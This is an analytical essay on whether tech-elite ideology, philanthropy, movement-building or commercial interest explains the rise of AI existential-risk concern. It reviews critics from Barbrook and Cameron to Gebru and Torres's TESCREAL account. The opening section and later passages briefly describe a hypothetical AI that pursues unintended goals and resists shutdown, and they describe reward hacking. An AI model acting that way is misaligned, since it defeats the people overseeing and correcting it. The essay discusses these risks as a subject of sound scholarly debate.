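# Did tech-elite ideology and wealth put AI risk on the agenda? The critics' accounts and the evidence

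## What are the critics trying to explain, and what kinds of explanation do they offer?

AI risk is the concern that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, up to human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The usual argument starts with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. AGI might lead to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at those tasks, and nobody has a reliable method for making such a system pursue the goals its makers intend. If it had other goals and could resist a shutdown, people might never regain control. Philosophers count this among the existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of permanent ruin for humanity's future.

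Around 2000, the idea that AI might destroy humanity was confined to a few internet mailing lists. In September 2026, Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reported a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of this. Many critics doubt that evidence was the main reason the idea spread. They point to what Silicon Valley's rich believe, fund and stand to gain.

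The critics are more suspicious because so many of the warnings come from the people building the technology. Josh Marshall, who edits the political news site Talking Points Memo, described the puzzle there in October 2026 in *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?* The AI industry, he wrote, tells the public that AI is essential and inevitable, and also that it may well exterminate everyone within a few years. Members of the same few movements are found both inside the companies and among the people giving the warnings.

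### The groups involved

Transhumanists think that people should use technology to surpass human biological limits, including ageing and death. The rationalist community formed around LessWrong, a website that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. Its members care about better reasoning and AI risk. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to choose how to do the most good. Nolan and Forlini trace EA to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill started a pledge to give at least 10% of one's income to the most effective charities.

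Longtermism, which came out of EA, is the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily, or most heavily, in what we do now. Extinction would prevent all later generations from existing, so longtermists want to prevent it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) notes that many of them name AI as the leading existential risk of this century. People can also come to worry about AI risk without this reasoning. Ozy Brennan, who defends these movements in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, points out that many effective altruists worry about AI but have no interest in transhumanism.

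Many of the critics belong to the AI ethics community, the researchers and advocates who focus on present harms of AI such as bias, surveillance and labour exploitation. They have little contact with the people they criticise. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used keywords and a language model to identify 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 on AI safety or AI ethics. The two fields were about equal in size, and 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. That figure probably overstates the separation, because just over half of the researchers with two or more papers had matched keywords from both fields, and "safety" here includes technical work on robustness that has little to do with extinction. Still, the two camps compete for money, talent and attention, so the critics also have a stake in the argument.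 A common complaint in AI ethics is that AI risk diverts all three from people whom AI is already harming.

### From mailing lists to the White House

Concern about AI risk took shape between about 2000 and 2013, on mailing lists and in small institutes. Yudkowsky at first looked forward to the "singularity", the point at which self-improving AI advances beyond human understanding. The philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist and now the movement's best-known critic, said Yudkowsky became anxious about it in the early 2000s. Torres was speaking in a 2023 conversation with the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who works on algorithmic bias, which Truthdig published as *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) dates the wider community to the same years. DeepMind started work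 on AGI in London in 2010, with early funding from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

Gebru recalls that more than ten years before the conversation, an acquaintance came back from an EA conference and said the investor Peter Thiel had told the audience to work on AI if they wanted to save the world. Gebru thought this was ridiculous, and at that time could avoid such people.

From 2014 to 2017 scientists and the press began to take notice. In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, and Elon Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat". Musk, Sam Altman and others started OpenAI in 2015. In 2016 *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper by a group of machine-learning researchers, turned the worry into five engineering problems. One was reward hacking, where a system gets a high score without doing the task the score was meant to measure. But recognition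 was patchy, and Gebru recalls that many people in the field laughed when Musk talked about AI as a demon.

Events over the next few years mattered mostly inside the industry. OpenAI built its first GPT model in 2018, and in 2021 seven of its former employees founded a rival, Anthropic.

AI risk then quickly gained political prominence between 2022 and 2026. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried put large sums into EA and longtermist causes, then went bankrupt in November, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tallinn co-founded, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and a one-sentence statement on extinction risk followed in May. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) list the political events that came next. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction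 warning to the European Parliament that September. California legislators passed SB 1047, a bill to make companies guard against catastrophic harm from their models, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. The governments that met at Bletchley Park in November 2023 also commissioned a standing scientific review. More than 100 experts worked on the edition published as *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026).

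The rise was not steady even then. In March 2026, *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*, from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, described a public that had moved on to using AI for school, work and children's parties. Six months later, Pentagon officials were denouncing effective altruism by name, and on 29 September AI executives attended a White House meeting on AI amid calls for a slowdown. An explanation of the rise therefore has to account for about twenty years of slow growth, a burst in 2023, a lull and a second burst.

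### Four explanations

The critics' accounts sort into four kinds, though few critics keep to only one.

- Ideology: AI risk rose because influential people held a worldview that made it seem urgent. Someone who expects trillions of future people to live among the stars, for instance, will find even a small chance of extinction intolerable.
- Patronage: AI risk rose because rich donors paid for research, institutions and policy staff. According to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, for example, the seed money for the Horizon Institute, which places technology fellows in government, came from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the largest funder of AI safety work.
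- Movement: AI risk rose because an organised community recruited people and produced its own body of knowledge. Ahmed and colleagues imagine a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, takes career advice from the same circle and ends up building language models at a tech company.
- Interest: AI risk rose because talk of catastrophe benefits AI companies. A product that could end the world sounds like a very powerful product, and investors pay for power.

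The four explanations (ideology, patronage, movement and commercial interest) can all be true at once, and Tallinn fits all of them. Torres counts him among the believers, he co-founded two organisations that study or campaign on existential risk, and Salon (2024) reports that he led the $124 million funding round that got Anthropic started. Open Philanthropy is a similar case. It was Horizon's first funder and also an early backer of OpenAI, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I*. Money can also flow from AI companies to the movement. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, expects Anthropic's stock market listing to send billions of dollars from the company back into EA.

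The ideology and interest explanations predict different behaviour in other circumstances, so evidence can in principle separate them. Suppose a chief executive warns that AI could kill everyone. If ideology explains the warning, the executive believes it, and any effect on the share price is a side effect. If interest explains it, the executive is trying to raise the share price and would stop if warnings began to cost money. The interest explanation also fits the early years poorly, because before 2010 there were hardly any AGI companies that could profit.

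The patronage and movement explanations make different predictions about what happens when the money stops. After Bankman-Fried's fund dissolved in 2022, Ahmed and colleagues found the community "still going strong". This is only weak evidence against a pure patronage explanation, because Open Philanthropy was still funding the community. Also, if a donor gives to AI safety because the argument was convincing, the idea has spread to that donor before any money is given, and that still has to be explained.

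### Building AGI and fearing it

Much of this criticism tries to explain why anyone is trying to build AGI, rather than how AI risk got on the agenda. Gebru and Torres coined the best-known label in the debate, TESCREAL, an acronym for transhumanism, longtermism and five related bodies of ideas. Gebru's research institute, DAIR, states the question behind their paper on its page *The TESCREAL Bundle*: how did AGI become a dominant goal in AI? Torres's popular version, *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* in Truthdig, also starts with the pursuit of AGI. Torres writes that Microsoft and Google want profit, but that profit is "only part of the picture", and the rest is a dream of immortality, abundance and space colonies that a superintelligence would deliver. In this account, fear comes later, when AGI seems close and some of the people who share the dream begin to think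 that AGI might turn on them.

The same goes for more recent work. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know About the Cult of AI*, links these beliefs to the wealth of Musk, whose company SpaceX told investors that the industry was on the verge of AGI. That promise may explain why investors bought the shares, but it doesn't explain why anyone would be frightened of AI.

Critics sometimes shift from one to the other. Bareis and colleagues write that the ties of Thiel and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen to Vice President JD Vance helped to move the existential-risk agenda to the centre of US policy. But Andreessen wants AI built as fast as possible and thinks the danger very small, as the Truthdig essay itself records, so his influence in Washington is an odd thing to cite as a source of alarm.

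Torres answers that the "doomers" and the accelerationists (people who want fast development with little regulation) hope for the same future and differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everyone on the way there. Brennan largely agrees that the two sides share common ground, such as the assumption that AI will be among the most important technologies in deciding the future. But shared assumptions cannot explain why only one side is afraid. The dates also fit poorly with the idea that the fear arose as AGI drew near, because in Torres's own chronology Yudkowsky was already worried in the early 2000s, when AGI was not in sight.

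### Where the idea came from, why it spread and whether it is true

These are separate questions, and a good answer to one can be useless for another.

The idea of AI risk is older than any of the groups above. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, quotes a 1960 essay in which Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned of a coming "catastrophe" in which machines dominate people. No donor or AI company prompted this warning. But Wang traces the present culture of AI safety to transhumanism as well as to cybernetics, so the idea's age does not establish who built a field around it.

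Explaining why concern about AI risk spread mostly means explaining why it spread when it did. The journalist Will Douglas Heaven, in a 2023 article that OODA Loop excerpted, observed that public talk about AI had moved in six months from chatbots writing sea shanties to human extinction. Millions of people had tried ChatGPT in that time, whereas nobody's worldview had changed that much. Fast Company Middle East combines this with the movement explanation, arguing that the app made people anxious and effective altruists had an argument ready for them. A simpler rival to all four explanations is that people grew more worried about AI because AI got much better. Anyone who attributes the rise in concern to belief or money has to show that these had an effect beyond that of the technology itself.

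Whether AI risk is real depends on how AI systems behave and how well people can control them, not on how rich the first people to worry about it were. Bareis and colleagues recognize this when they complain that earlier work sorted believers by ideology and hardly examined whether the futures they feared were plausible. They read 81 peer-reviewed papers on the subject and found many bold claims with thin support. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* also examines the arguments for the danger, and notes that if they fail, the case for spending on AI rather than on poverty or disease gets weaker. Brennan, from the other side, thinks the real disagreement is over facts, because someone who expects AI to drive humanity extinct within thirty years will worry about it with or without a philosophy of the far future. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities,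 Risks, and Safeguards* reports that the safety report's contributors caution that experts differ widely on how likely a loss of control is.

Most of the criticism dates from after 2021. Gebru has said that the people she criticizes were once fringe and easy to ignore, but that "in the last few years" they were at the forefront of the funding, and she could no longer do her job without dealing with them. That is a fair reason to write about them, but it comes from their years of political prominence, as do most of the grants, government fellows and company valuations that critics cite. This evidence cannot explain why a handful of people took up the idea in 2003, or why some scientists had accepted it by 2016. For those years the critics need other evidence, such as who paid for the small institutes and what the first converts believed beforehand. The ideology explanation reaches back furthest,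 since Torres traces the bundle to the late 1980s, but a worldview that had existed for more than thirty years does not by itself explain why the rest of the world started listening in 2023.

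## How did critics explain the fear of AI before the word TESCREAL existed?

Critics had been explaining Silicon Valley's beliefs about intelligent machines for almost thirty years before Gebru and Torres introduced the acronym TESCREAL in 2023. In the 1990s the computer industry showed little fear of such machines, and the first critics tried to explain its optimism. Later writers used the same theories to explain fear, but the theories didn't always fit.

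### The Californian Ideology and "cybernetic totalism"

*The Californian Ideology* (1995), by the University of Westminster media theorists Barbrook and Cameron, used class to explain how San Francisco's hippies and Silicon Valley's free-market entrepreneurs had come to share a creed. It argued that the industry depended on a "virtual class" of engineers and designers, who were well paid and fairly free at work but lived from contract to contract. They couldn't challenge the market, and they resented interference from anyone in authority. Technological determinism, the belief that technology shapes society by its own momentum, spared them the conflict because they could expect machines to bring freedom without political struggle or sacrifice on their part.

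Barbrook and Cameron discuss AI only near the end of their essay. In their view, white Californians lived off the labour of a poorer, darker-skinned workforce and feared that it would one day revolt. They interpreted the search for AI as a wish to replace these workers with a Golem, "a strong and loyal slave". In some versions of the legend the Golem turns on its makers, but Barbrook and Cameron don't use this to explain the fear of AI.

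They also had little direct evidence about Californians. Barbrook told the media scholar Nathan Schneider, in *Polemic Becomes Canon* (2023), that they were too busy setting up a master's degree to do research in the Bay Area. They relied on books and magazines, and used the internet to find sources that "backed up our critique" of Wired magazine. Even so, the essay still describes the accelerationists well. *Thirty Years On, the Californian Ideology is Alive and Well* (Schneider, 2025) applies it to today's AI companies and quotes Marc Andreessen telling The New York Times that the Californian ideology "was real and correct". But people who hold that ideology want the state to stay out of the way, so the essay is a poor guide to people who ask governments for pauses and safety laws.

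The virtual-reality pioneer Jaron Lanier wrote about the fear itself, which he knew from his colleagues. His *One Half a Manifesto* (Lanier, 2000) gave the name "cybernetic totalism" to six beliefs he kept meeting among them. They believed that patterns of information are the best way to understand reality, that people are only such patterns, that subjective experience is an illusion or a side effect, and that something like Darwinian evolution explains all creativity. They also expected Moore's law, the steady doubling of computing power for a given price, to improve software as much as hardware. The sixth belief was that computers would soon become masters of matter and life, perhaps around 2020, and that human life would then end or change beyond recognition.

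In Lanier's account, anyone who accepts the first five beliefs and watches chips get faster will probably reason their way to the sixth, a coming cataclysm. He thought the doctrine spread because it was intellectually pleasing, because it let technologists feel superior to every other discipline, and because its believers were building the technologies that everyone else had to use. His evidence came from people he knew. He reported, without having counted, that "a large number" of his friends and colleagues believed in some version of the coming doom, and that technologists were more vocal about it than natural scientists.

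Two of the people Lanier was criticising partly agreed with him. Sandberg (2000), a transhumanist writing on the Extropians' mailing list, agreed that there was a lot of badly thought-out fluff on the subject and admitted he had written some of it. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions were one of Lanier's main targets, agreed in *One Half an Argument* that subjective experience is real and matters.

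Lanier was not afraid of AI, because he thought software was terrible. Ten years earlier his laptop had taken an hour to index its files, and his new, much faster one needed all night. He expected the next half century of software to go like the last, producing "a planet of helpdesks" and no superintelligence. He did fear that the very rich might buy near-immortality and become almost a separate species. His forecast about software has gone badly, since computers now write a great deal of working software themselves. That doesn't make him wrong about why his friends believed what they did, which was a separate claim, although readers who liked one claim tended to get the other with it.

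### Salvation in the robotics lab

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion at Manhattan College, was the first to put these suspicions in scholarly form. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) compared popular science books on robotics and AI with early Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. He found the same three elements in both: alienation from the present world, longing for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of humans so that they can live there in purified bodies. In the AI version, people frustrated by the limits of the body will load their minds into machines. Its main prophets are Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec.

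Two years later, Geraci made a stronger claim in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, calling such beliefs "the result of pervasive Judaeo-Christian apocalyptic beliefs" in Western culture. For his book of the same year, he also interviewed roboticists and users of the virtual world Second Life, which makes him the only critic here who did anything like ethnography. The book added an institutional mechanism, in which researchers who promise transcendence win prestige for their field, and with it money. The publisher's description lists government research funding among the things the idea has affected.

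Interviews are good evidence of what roboticists hope for, but weaker evidence of why an agency paid for a robot, because governments have ordinary military and industrial reasons to want robots. Geraci was also explaining hope rather than fear. His subjects expected to live forever, and none of his three elements requires anyone to fear the machines.

### Explaining alarm, 2015 to 2017

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, and by 2015 effective altruists were taking up AI risk as a cause. That summer Dylan Matthews, a Vox columnist who shared the movement's aims, attended its conference at Google's Mountain View campus and wrote *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015). He concluded that the movement's ideas increasingly reflected "the class position and interests of the movement's members", as The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Has Effective Altruism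 Lost Its Focus on Real Problems?* (2015) quoted him. Most of those members were white men in the tech industry, and in his account the computer scientists among them had convinced one another that the best way to save the world was to do computer science.

Matthews also objected to their arithmetic. When he pressed people on how small the chance of reducing AI risk might be, they commonly answered that even a tiny chance outweighs global poverty if 10^52 future people are at stake, according to the excerpts in *My expected value is bigger than yours (from Vox)* (2021). On that reasoning, a project with one chance in 10^40 of saving all those people is worth 10^12 lives, more than a hundred times the number now alive. Matthews replied that one could defend just about anything this way. He was right, but his objection doesn't apply to people who think the danger is large and near, because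 their case doesn't depend on there being 10^52 future people.

A group of effective altruists replied in *Effective altruism is a big tent* that the article was well worth reading and that their movement had always challenged received wisdom and followed evidence. This doesn't answer the point about class, since class may affect which evidence people find convincing. Matthews's own history of the movement provides a better reply. He wrote that it began with global poverty and moved towards AI later. If tech workers dominated it throughout, their class position can't explain the move. Perhaps the membership changed first, but he couldn't have learned that from one weekend.

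Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, made a related argument about power in her 2016 New York Times article *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*. In a passage reproduced by Boing Boing, she wrote that the loudest voices on superintelligence were affluent white men, and "perhaps, for them, the biggest threat" was an artificially intelligent apex predator. On this argument, people at the top of society have little to fear from a biased algorithm, so they think about what could one day be more powerful than they are, while people who already suffer discrimination have more immediate worries.

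Crawford's examples of sexist and racist software support the second half of this. For the first half she had only her observation about who was loudest, and she rightly qualified the claim with "perhaps". If the idea is right, people lower on the social scale should worry less about AI. In the 2026 Politico poll, most Americans shared the worry. That counts somewhat against the idea but doesn't refute it, because ten years of publicity can spread a worry well beyond the people who started it.

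One of these critics, the web developer Maciej Cegłowski, spoke at a conference in Zagreb in October 2016 and posted the text on his site, Idle Words, as *Superintelligence* (2016). He distinguished two ways of judging a strange argument. Suppose people in robes come to your door and make an airtight case that a UFO will arrive in two years. Taking the inside view means examining their case, while taking the outside view means noticing that they wear robes, live in a remote compound and speak in unison.

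On the substance, Cegłowski attacked the idea that intelligence is a single quantity that a machine could keep increasing. He argued that even Stephen Hawking could not have persuaded a cat to get into a carrier, and that Intel's best chip designers, stranded on a desert island, would need centuries to make a chip, because most of what we call intelligence is spread across a civilisation. He added that the neural networks succeeding in 2016 had no obvious part that a program could adjust to make itself more intelligent.

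Looking from the outside, he saw a religion, "Religion 2.0", that atheists could join because its members build their god instead of believing in one. He counted four separate ways it offers immortality. Its followers also hear that time is short, that they are the heroes, and that the cause needs money. He recalled that people under communism had heard the same excuse for present misery, that the world had to be fixed first. His evidence was his long acquaintance with the industry and his attention to how people in it talked. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) was still recommending the talk this June.

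Gray (2017) answered Cegłowski point by point in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. But much of the answer is already in the story Cegłowski opens with. In 1945 physicists at Los Alamos wondered whether an atomic test might set the atmosphere on fire. An outsider would have seen brilliant men in a remote compound talking about burning the sky, but they did the calculation and found a margin of safety. Cegłowski argues that they could do it because they understood nuclear reactions, whereas nobody understands minds that well. That is true, but it offers little reassurance, because it means nobody can calculate a margin of safety for AI.

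He also called AI risk "completely inaccessible to experiment given our current technology". He was wise to limit the claim to current technology. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had appeared earlier that year and discussed reward hacking, which researchers can produce and study in a lab.

### Chiang's strawberry fields

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang came closest to a psychological theory of the fear. *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (Chiang, 2017) takes up Elon Musk's example of an AI that is told to pick strawberries and ends up covering the Earth in strawberry fields. Chiang argues that this absurd story persuades technologists because they already work for companies that behave the same way. Start-ups pursue exponential growth and the destruction of their competitors. Facebook's motto was "move fast and break things", and Uber steered drivers with bad credit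 into car loans and took the payments out of their earnings. In Chiang's view, executives imagine a superintelligence that will stop at nothing because they ran their own companies that way.

Chiang rejects the simpler theory that tech companies spread the fear to distract people from their own conduct. If they did, Mark Zuckerberg should be giving the loudest warnings, but he was "pretty complacent about AI". Chiang therefore takes the fear to be sincere. However, Zuckerberg's complacency is just as hard to explain under Chiang's own theory that executives project their ruthlessness onto machines, since Zuckerberg's company made "break things" its motto and he should therefore be very afraid of AI.

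The best-known reply to Chiang is *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), which the psychiatrist Scott Alexander published on his blog, Slate Star Codex. His main complaint was that a clever person can find this sort of resemblance anywhere. For example, one could say that Watson and Crick imagined a molecule of two intertwined strands because they worked closely as a pair, but that would have no bearing on the structure of DNA. Alexander added that corporations and a future AI might resemble each other for a good reason, since both pursue a goal without regard for the other things people value. One of his commenters argued that because Chiang thinks runaway corporations are dangerous, comparing AI to them should not reassure anyone.

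Alexander was less fair in claiming that Chiang offered the analogy as proof that the fears are absurd. Chiang had other reasons, among them that the idea of superintelligence is too vague to support any predictions. Olsen's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show* summarises a later article in which Chiang argued directly against the idea that programs could design ever better versions of themselves.

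Alexander's history also needs a correction, because Peter Thiel was already giving money to Yudkowsky's institute in the 2000s. Alexander wrote that the worry came from Bostrom in Oxford and Yudkowsky, who he thought was then in Chicago, and that the philosopher David Chalmers and Stephen Hawking endorsed it before the tycoons did. Chiang, however, was asking why technologists find the idea plausible, which is a fair question regardless of where the idea originated.

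### What a likeness to religion can show

The religious comparison has outlasted all the others. Geraci's three elements describe Kurzweil and Moravec very well, but they describe AI risk badly. Someone who thinks a badly designed system may kill everybody does not expect a heavenly world or a purified body, and holding that belief does not save anyone. Prophets of the biblical apocalypse thought that God had fixed the outcome, whereas people who worry about AI mostly think that engineers or governments could still prevent the disaster, which is why they campaign.

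Cegłowski connects the hope to the fear by treating them as one set of beliefs. He maintained that anyone persuaded by AI risk must also accept nanotechnology, uploaded minds and the conquest of the galaxy. *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) likewise starts from Geraci's techno-utopians and extends the comparison to today's talk of doom. Some people did hold both, including Yudkowsky, who looked forward to the singularity before he feared it. The comparison therefore helps us understand the first believers, but it is much less useful for understanding an engineer who has no interest in living forever and worries that nobody knows how to keep control of a very capable system.

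Similarities between texts are not enough to show that Judaeo-Christian belief *caused* these ideas, as Geraci claims, because many stories about the end of the present order have the same outline. Lanier saw Marxism's doctrine of historical predestination in cybernetic totalism, and Cegłowski likened Silicon Valley's promises to those of communism. Warnings about nuclear war can also follow this outline. To show that one tradition produced another, a historian would have to trace what the early believers had read and how they grew up, or compare them with technologists in countries where apocalyptic religion has little influence. If Japanese or Chinese engineers had developed the same fear independently, the causal claim would be doubtful.

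The likeness can explain why the belief appeals to people and why they find it hard to give up. If a belief gives people a purpose and a place among friends, some of them will hold it on thin evidence, so the number of sincere believers is a weaker reason to think it true. Cegłowski is persuasive on this point. He is less persuasive about "the comforts of faith", because it isn't obvious why people would find it comforting to expect a machine to kill their children.

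None of this shows whether the danger is real. Alexander compares the situation to Hollywood, where celebrities campaign on global warming and some of them behave appallingly. Their private lives are not evidence about the effects of carbon dioxide.

### From a type of person to a philosophy, 2021 and 2022

The critics of the 2010s wrote mostly about a type of person, whether nerd, tycoon or convert. In 2021 Torres began writing about the philosophy of longtermism in essays for Current Affairs and Aeon. Torres argued that if trillions of future lives count as much as ours, then only the loss of that whole future is a true catastrophe, and lesser disasters matter very little. Torres cited longtermists' own publications as evidence. Bostrom had called the worst disasters of the past "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". The philosopher Nick Beckstead had argued that, other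 things being equal, saving a life in a rich country matters substantially more than saving one in a poor country, because of its effects on the future.

Quotations like these are better evidence than observations from a weekend at a conference, because anyone can check them. They show what a few influential philosophers were willing to write but, as Brennan's point about near-term extinction suggests, not how many people came to fear AI by this route. Torres was also more concerned with what longtermism might excuse than with how concern about AI risk had spread.

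Criticism from inside the field followed in December 2021, when Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who worked at existential-risk institutes in Oxford and Cambridge, posted a paper called *Democratising Risk*. They argued that the study of existential risk was dominated by one outlook, which they named the "techno-utopian approach". It combined transhumanism, longtermism and total utilitarianism, the view that the best world is the one with the largest sum of well-being. Under this approach, humanity suffers an existential catastrophe if it survives but never reaches a technologically advanced future. Cremer and Kemp did not object to studying extinction, but they wanted more kinds of people to do it. They objected that a small and unrepresentative group had built its own values into the definition of the risk, and then advised everyone else about it.

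The events before publication drew as much attention as the paper. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the pair described losing sleep, friends and collaborators. They wrote that many effective altruists had read the draft fairly, but others had tried to stop its publication, largely because they feared it would offend the field's funders. The post named none of these people, so outsiders can't tell whether they were trying to suppress the paper or giving sound advice about a weak draft. If the account is accurate, though, donors can shape a field without doing anything, because researchers guess what the donors would dislike and discourage one another from writing it.

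Gebru's explanation centred on money. Her essay in Wired came out at the end of November 2022, within weeks of Bankman-Fried's bankruptcy and in the same week as ChatGPT. She argued that billionaires close to effective altruism had funded a brand of "AI safety" that drew talented students towards imaginary dangers. The same money had helped to start OpenAI and Anthropic, which then raced to build the large language models whose harms she had been documenting. Her evidence was a list of donors and the organisations they had backed, which makes her case stronger than any theory about projection, since grants leave records. But Microsoft had invested a billion dollars in OpenAI in 2019 for commercial reasons, so philanthropy was by then only part of the funding for the race. In 2023 Gebru and Torres combined their accounts, presenting the philosophy that Torres had been attacking as the motive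 for the spending that Gebru had described.

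## What does the TESCREAL account claim, and does it hold together?

Torres first set out the acronym in a Twitter thread in March 2023 and explained it in Truthdig that June. In April 2024 the online journal First Monday published Gebru and Torres's scholarly version, *The TESCREAL Bundle*. Gebru had founded DAIR after losing her job at Google in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. Torres, a former believer, recalls in *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL* (2026) reading Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* in about 2006 and working as a research assistant on its sequel ten years later. By July 2025 Torres held a postdoctoral post in ethics at Case Western Reserve University in Ohio, according to Tribune's *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite* (2025).

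Gebru and Torres start with an engineering objection. Companies spend billions on AGI without agreeing on what it is. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, an online guide to the paper, lists several definitions. OpenAI's charter describes systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, while the standard AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, describes a universal algorithm for learning and acting in any environment. Gebru and Torres object that a machine meant for every task has no particular job to test it on, so nobody can show that it is safe the way an engineer would for a bridge. They argue that so many well-funded organisations want to build one anyway because the people who set the goal and paid for the early work shared a worldview.

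The DAIR paper draws on the writings of leading figures, journalists' reports on who funded whom, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism. These methods are good for finding connections but poor for finding out how much difference a connection made, which requires comparison with similar people who didn't hold the beliefs.

### The seven ideologies

The letters in TESCREAL roughly follow the order in which the movements appeared, although LessWrong is a year older than the cosmists' manifesto. Most of the dates below come from Globaia.

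| Ideology | Who started it | A central text | Main idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word in 1957; a movement formed in the late 1980s | Huxley's essay "Transhumanism" (1957) | Humanity should use technology to transcend itself |
| Extropianism | Max More and Tom Morrow, who founded the Extropy Institute in 1988 | More's *Extropian Principles* | Intelligence and lifespan can grow without limit, and free markets should steer |
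| Singularitarianism | An Extropian named Mark Plus coined "singularitarian" in 1991 | Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) | Self-improving AI will soon cause a break in human history |
| Cosmism (the modern kind) | The AI researcher Ben Goertzel | Goertzel's *A Cosmist Manifesto* (2010) | Uploaded minds and sentient AI will spread through the universe and rebuild it |
| Rationalism | Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong in 2009 | Yudkowsky's essays on LessWrong | People can train themselves to reason better |
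| Effective altruism | William MacAskill and Toby Ord, around the Centre for Effective Altruism (2011) | MacAskill's *Doing Good Better* (2015) | Use evidence and calculation to do the most good |
| Longtermism | Nick Bostrom, then MacAskill and the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves | Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" (2003); Greaves and MacAskill's "The Case for Strong Longtermism" (2019) | Effects on the far future matter most |

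The seven ideologies overlap, and a stricter count might include only three or four. Torres regards Extropianism, singularitarianism and cosmism as variations on transhumanism, and says Extropianism is mostly defunct. Brennan calls cosmism a near-synonym of Extropianism. Longtermism grew out of effective altruism.

### Why one bundle?

Torres compares the seven movements to suburbs that have sprawled into one another, with no clear borders. New movements grew out of old ones and the same people moved between them, as the documented careers of Bostrom and Yudkowsky illustrate. Bostrom was an active Extropian in the 1990s, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 and calculated in 2003 how many digital people the universe might hold. He founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 and became one of the most influential thinkers in effective altruism. Yudkowsky went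 from the Extropians to the Singularity Institute, which he founded in 2000, and then to LessWrong.

The movements also share a picture of a good future, in which people leave their biology behind and spread into space. Gebru and Torres's last reason for grouping them is their influence on AI, and the evidence for this is the strongest. Goertzel co-edited the first book on AGI, published in 2007. Its title came from a suggestion by Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind. In 2010 Legg's co-founder Demis Hassabis approached Peter Thiel for money after the Singularity Summit, a conference that Yudkowsky's institute had helped start, and Thiel invested. No company was then making money from anything like AGI, so it is reasonable to think that these people were acting on beliefs about the future.

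In Truthdig, Torres calls the ideologies "no less integral" to the AGI race than profit. Equal weight may be about right for 2010 or 2015, but it is hard to defend for 2026, when a company might pursue AGI for the revenue alone. DeepSeek, which grew out of a Chinese hedge fund rather than the Extrop
ian movement, also names AGI as its goal. It may have copied that goal from OpenAI, in which case the ideology would still have set the direction for everyone else, but someone would have to show that it did.

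Gebru and Torres's claim is about the leaders and funders of AGI work. They concede that many people who work on AGI don't hold these views and may not know how close they are to them.

### Paradise and doom

Gebru and Torres describe utopia and apocalypse as "two sides of the same coin". Both visions assume that AGI would be powerful enough to remake the world. An AGI that shared human values would cure disease and abolish scarcity, while one that didn't might kill everyone. Bostrom held both views in *Superintelligence*, where he called doom the "default outcome" of a misaligned AGI but still thought that people should build an aligned one.

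That leaves doomers and accelerationists disagreeing about how likely AI is to end in catastrophe. At one end, Marc Andreessen calls developing AI "a moral obligation". The Future of Life Institute is somewhere in the middle. At the other end, Yudkowsky expects that any superhuman AI built under present conditions will kill everyone.

Longtermism then raises the stakes, because Bostrom's estimate of at least 10^58 future digital people makes eight billion deaths look small. Torres cites evidence that Yudkowsky thinks along these lines. Asked how many people may die to prevent AGI, Yudkowsky replied that there should be enough survivors to rebuild a population, because then "there's still a chance of reaching the stars someday". His reason shows that he does not fear only for people now living.

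So the account offers an explanation for both the fear of AGI and the race to build it. People who dream of a posthuman future think about AGI before anyone else, and they have more to lose if it goes wrong.

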